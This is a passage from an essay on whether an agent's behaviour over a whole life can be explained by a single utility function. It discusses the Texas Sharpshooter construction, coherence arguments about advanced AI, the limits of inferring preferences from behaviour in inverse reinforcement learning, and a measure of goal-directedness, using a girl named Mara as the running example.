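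A ranking with only two levels of outcome satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. One LessWrong critic argued that a function with only the values 0 and 1 can't satisfy them, because they require a continuous range of values. But the axioms require that range only for lotteries, and a 40 per cent chance of a history that follows π has an expected utility of 0.4. The function's fault is that it is empty, which the axioms don't rule out.

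### The target around the bullet holes

Daniel Dewey, who was studying how machines could learn what to value, gave a version of this proof in 2011. He used it to explain why he couldn't find any behaviour typical of utility maximizers in general. Every agent is a utility maximizer, so no behaviour sets them apart.

Some people on LessWrong concluded from constructions like this one that humans have utility functions after all. Critics called the result the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. They objected that a simulation built this way has to run a copy of the agent to find out what it would do, assign that action the value 1, and then perform it, so the value plays no part in choosing the action.

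A defender replied that the simulation is a utility maximizer because it assigns a utility to each action and chooses the action with the highest. It also predicts the agent's behaviour as well as the original model did, and is only slightly more complicated. All of this is correct, but the predictions come from the copy of the agent. Without a copy of Mara, we can't use the formula to predict whether she will want to dance next year.

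Another defender admitted that, if all else fails, we can say the subject had a strong preference for sneezing at three seconds past 3:15 on a particular afternoon in October 2011. He didn't think such functions were good explanations. People mostly act for comprehensible purposes, so the simplest functions that fit their behaviour should look quite different. This is a better defence than the existence proof because it could turn out to be wrong, but it requires the function to be simple, which the proof doesn't.

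### Restricting what the function can rank

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah used the same construction against an argument about advanced AI. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent, and people often took this to mean that such agents would pursue goals. Shah pointed out that a robot that only twitches also maximizes a utility function, one that favours histories full of the right twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that whatever an agent has done, its behaviour is consistent with having a utility function that ranks that history above every other.

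Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, concluded that Shah was broadly right but had made the issue look simpler than it is. Ngo later lost confidence in two of his definitions but stood by the general argument. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as an outcome. Suppose Mara, at fifteen, leaves the dance floor for the chess room, gets bored, and goes back to dancing. If the outcomes are momentary states, she seems to prefer each room to the other. If they are whole afternoons, she likes variety. If they are whole histories that include everything the agent does, the theory excludes no behaviour.

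The usual reply is to restrict the objects of preference, which can restore a great deal of content. Suppose Mara chooses once between each pair of ten activities. Her 45 choices can form about 35 trillion patterns, but only 3,628,800 of them, or about one in 9.7 million, fit a strict ranking of the ten activities. If her answers fit one, the claim that she has such a ranking has passed a severe test, and an observer who has seen some of her answers can often predict the rest. If a utility function may also rank the act of giving each answer, every one of the 35 trillion patterns fits some function.

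A useful choice of objects, between "chess" and "everything that ever happens", is activities at particular ages, together with sums of money. A constant function can then include the values that Mara puts on chess and dancing at each age. The comment *Utility functions that are a function of time (or other context)* explains why this is still one function. It can favour different things at different times without giving an agent any reason to adopt another function.

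This version predicts that if Mara, at nine, holds a ticket for a dancing class at fifteen and knows how her tastes will develop, she will keep it. Suppose she instead pays ten cents to exchange it for a chess ticket, and at fifteen, having learned nothing new, pays ten cents to change it back. Her first exchange implies that she ranks chess at fifteen, with ten cents less, above dancing at fifteen. Her second implies that she ranks dancing at fifteen, with twenty cents less, above chess at fifteen with ten cents less. Together, these imply that she ranks dancing with twenty cents less above the same dancing with all her money. No constant function over dated activities and money can produce that ranking if she prefers more money to less.

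So Mara's exchanges of the ticket, which couldn't show that she broke the axioms at either age, can refute this particular claim about her whole life. A defender could still rescue the claim by letting the function rank the exchanges, so that paying, waiting and paying again is what she wanted all along. But then nothing she could have done with the ticket would count against the claim.

Even with a modest restriction on the utility function, we can sometimes explain away counterexamples in this way. *The Domain of Your Utility Function* discusses the view that people can only ever choose between the experiences they expect to have. Someone who says she would die to save others seems to be a counterexample, but a defender of the view can reply that she must expect enough satisfaction in her last moments to outweigh the rest of the life she would give up. Some people may expect that, but if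 we infer the satisfaction only from the sacrifice, restricting the function to experiences has gained us nothing.

Under other restrictions, the theory makes substantial claims about behaviour, but it is false. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* observes that we predict the behaviour of people and other animals poorly if we assume they maximize a single fixed function over states of the world. It suggests instead, as low-confidence speculation, that people have values which influence their decisions differently in different contexts. The objection to a fixed function is much safer than this alternative, since almost everybody has changed their mind about something, as Mara did about dancing.

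Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended part of the argument that Shah had attacked. She held that coherence arguments still imply a pressure on agents to pursue goals. For example, a girl who notices that she keeps paying to swap tickets has a reason to stop. If Grace is right, dated functions may fit people better as they grow up. But a pressure on how agents develop doesn't support the idea that one function described them earlier.

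### Can simplicity pick out the real one?

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduced Shah's argument to two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximizing some utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. Fernandez accepted this but thought the argument left out an important connection between maximizing a utility function and being goal-directed.

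Simplicity is the obvious candidate for the connection, because some functions are much shorter to state than the behaviour they explain. "Mara likes to be where her friends are" might account for hundreds of her choices, including choices in places where nobody has watched her. The sharpshooter's function for the same choices is as long as the list of them. A defender might therefore say that Mara's real utility function is the simplest one that fits. The claim that a single simple function covers her whole life would then be substantive, and probably ambitious.

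Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that this isn't enough if we allow that people are sometimes irrational. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they split the explanation of behaviour into a reward function R, for what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. Here are three explanations of why Mara dances at fifteen.

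| Explanation | Reward for chess | Reward for dancing | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3 | 4 | Takes the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −3 | −4 | Takes the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Dances whatever the rewards are |

All three predict the same behaviour, but what would help her depends on which is right. If the first is right, we should give her a dancing ticket. If the second is right, she always makes the wrong choice and would be better off with chess. If the third is right, it makes no difference what we give her.

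Preferring simpler explanations does not reliably rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the true account of Mara's wants and of all her habits of thought takes a million bits. Running the planner on the reward function produces her policy, so a program for the policy need be only slightly longer than a million bits. Adding "ignore the reward, and let every reward be zero" takes a few more bits and turns that program into the indifferent explanation. Adding two minus signs to the true account gives the anti-rational explanation. So the true account can never be simpler than these rivals by more than a small fixed amount.

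The true account may well be more complicated, because it has to separate what Mara wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it, while the indifferent explanation needs only the behaviour that results. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need further assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which we can't derive from behaviour and simplicity alone.

How much this result matters depends on what someone means by a utility function. If utility only summarizes choices, as Binmore holds, the anti-rational explanation is ruled out by definition, because whatever Mara reliably chooses gets the higher number. The result is more serious for a defender who thinks Mara has a hidden utility function that she sometimes fails to act on. Most defenders of a whole-life function need to say this, because they have to explain why she chose chess when she was nine.

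### More assumptions and more observations

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to work out an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in an early paper from 2000 that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since every policy is then equally good. To learn more about the agent's rewards, researchers make assumptions about how it chooses.

A common assumption is that the agent chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(βR), so it chooses better options more often, and β measures how reliably it does so. If β is 1, Mara at fifteen picks dancing over chess about 73 per cent of the time. An observer who sees this frequency, and who assumes the formula and the value of β, can calculate that dancing is worth 1 more than chess to her. This rules out the indifferent and anti-rational explanations, but only because the formula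 already excluded them.

Choices with later consequences are harder to interpret. Suppose Mara takes a bus to her dancing class instead of spending the afternoon at home, which is worth 1 to her. She may get nothing from the bus ride and 4 from the dancing, or she may like buses and get 2 from boarding and 2 from the dancing. The total is 4 either way, so she takes the bus. We could tell which is true by sending the bus to the waiting room, which is worth 0, instead of the class. She would still board if she likes buses, but would stay at home if she cares only about the dancing.

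Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch generalised this idea in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). They assumed an agent that chooses with a known amount of randomness. Many reward functions fit its behaviour in one environment. But an observer who also sees how it behaves with the same rewards in a sufficiently different environment, or with a different discount rate, can recover the rewards up to an added constant. Dekel and colleagues had used lotteries on menus for a similar purpose.

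The rewards that researchers infer depend heavily on their assumptions about how the agent chooses. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2024 that fairly small errors in these assumptions can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. In 2019, Rohin Shah and three colleagues had tried to learn people's biases along with their rewards, but they still had to assume either that the person was close to rational or that they already knew what she wanted in some of the tasks. In ordinary life we often do know what people want. We take it for granted, for example, that a child who cries when she loses her ticket wanted to keep it.

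All these methods require observing an agent in several situations while its reward function stays the same, which is difficult over a whole life. If the rewards may change with age, an observer has to watch Mara in several situations at nine, then again at ten, and so on, and can't return to an earlier age for more evidence. The observer can include her age in the description of each situation and call the function constant, but then what she does at nine is no evidence about her rewards at fifteen unless someone adds a rule that connects the two ages. A defender of the fixed function could look for that rule in other children by assuming that their tastes develop in the same way as hers, which is a testable claim about how tastes change.

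### A test that an attribution can fail

Matt MacDermott and colleagues offered a way to measure how well a utility function explains behaviour in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Their method compares two predictions. One treats the agent as pursuing a given utility function U with some degree of reliability, and as behaving as randomly as possible otherwise. The other treats it as choosing completely at random. The score is the improvement in prediction:

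score(U) = the maximum over β of the expected sum, over all the agent's decisions, of log P_β(action) − log(1/n).

Here n is the number of available actions, and P_β(action) is the probability of the agent's action if it pursues U with reliability β. For a single choice, the formula with e^(βU) gives P_β. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits, and a choice between two options can add at most one bit.

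Suppose that at nine Mara chooses chess over dancing 90 per cent of the time. A function that ranks chess above dancing scores about 0.53 bits per choice. Suppose also that at fifteen she chooses dancing 90 per cent of the time, and that we observe equally many choices at both ages. Over the whole record, the same function scores nothing, because with any β other than 0 it predicts worse than a coin flip. An undated function therefore fails the test on Mara's life. A dated function that assigns chess 3 and dancing 1 at nine, and chess 3 and dancing 4 at fifteen, does fairly well, scoring about 0.50 bits per choice over the whole record.

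The test can also distinguish Mara from the timer if their circumstances let them behave differently. Suppose that during the first thirteen years someone often swaps the two buttons on the ticket machine, so that the left one gives chess half the time and dancing half the time, and puts up a notice saying which is which. Mara reads the notice and presses the button for chess, again 90 per cent of the time. The timer keeps pressing the left button. A function that values chess tickets still scores 0.53 bits per choice for Mara, but zero for the timer, because the timer gets chess only half the time.

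Someone who wants to call the timer an agent could propose a function that values pressing the left button, and the timer would then get the full bit. So the score is informative only if we restrict the candidate functions to those that value results in the world, such as which ticket comes out, rather than the agent's own movements. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goal-directedness towards particular functions or variables. Their method also gives the same score to an agent that reliably avoids what U values as to one that reliably pursues it, because β may be negative, so it does not settle Armstrong and Mindermann's choice between R and −R.

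The score is a sum over an agent's decisions. Mara made no decisions before she was born, so every utility function scores zero for those years.
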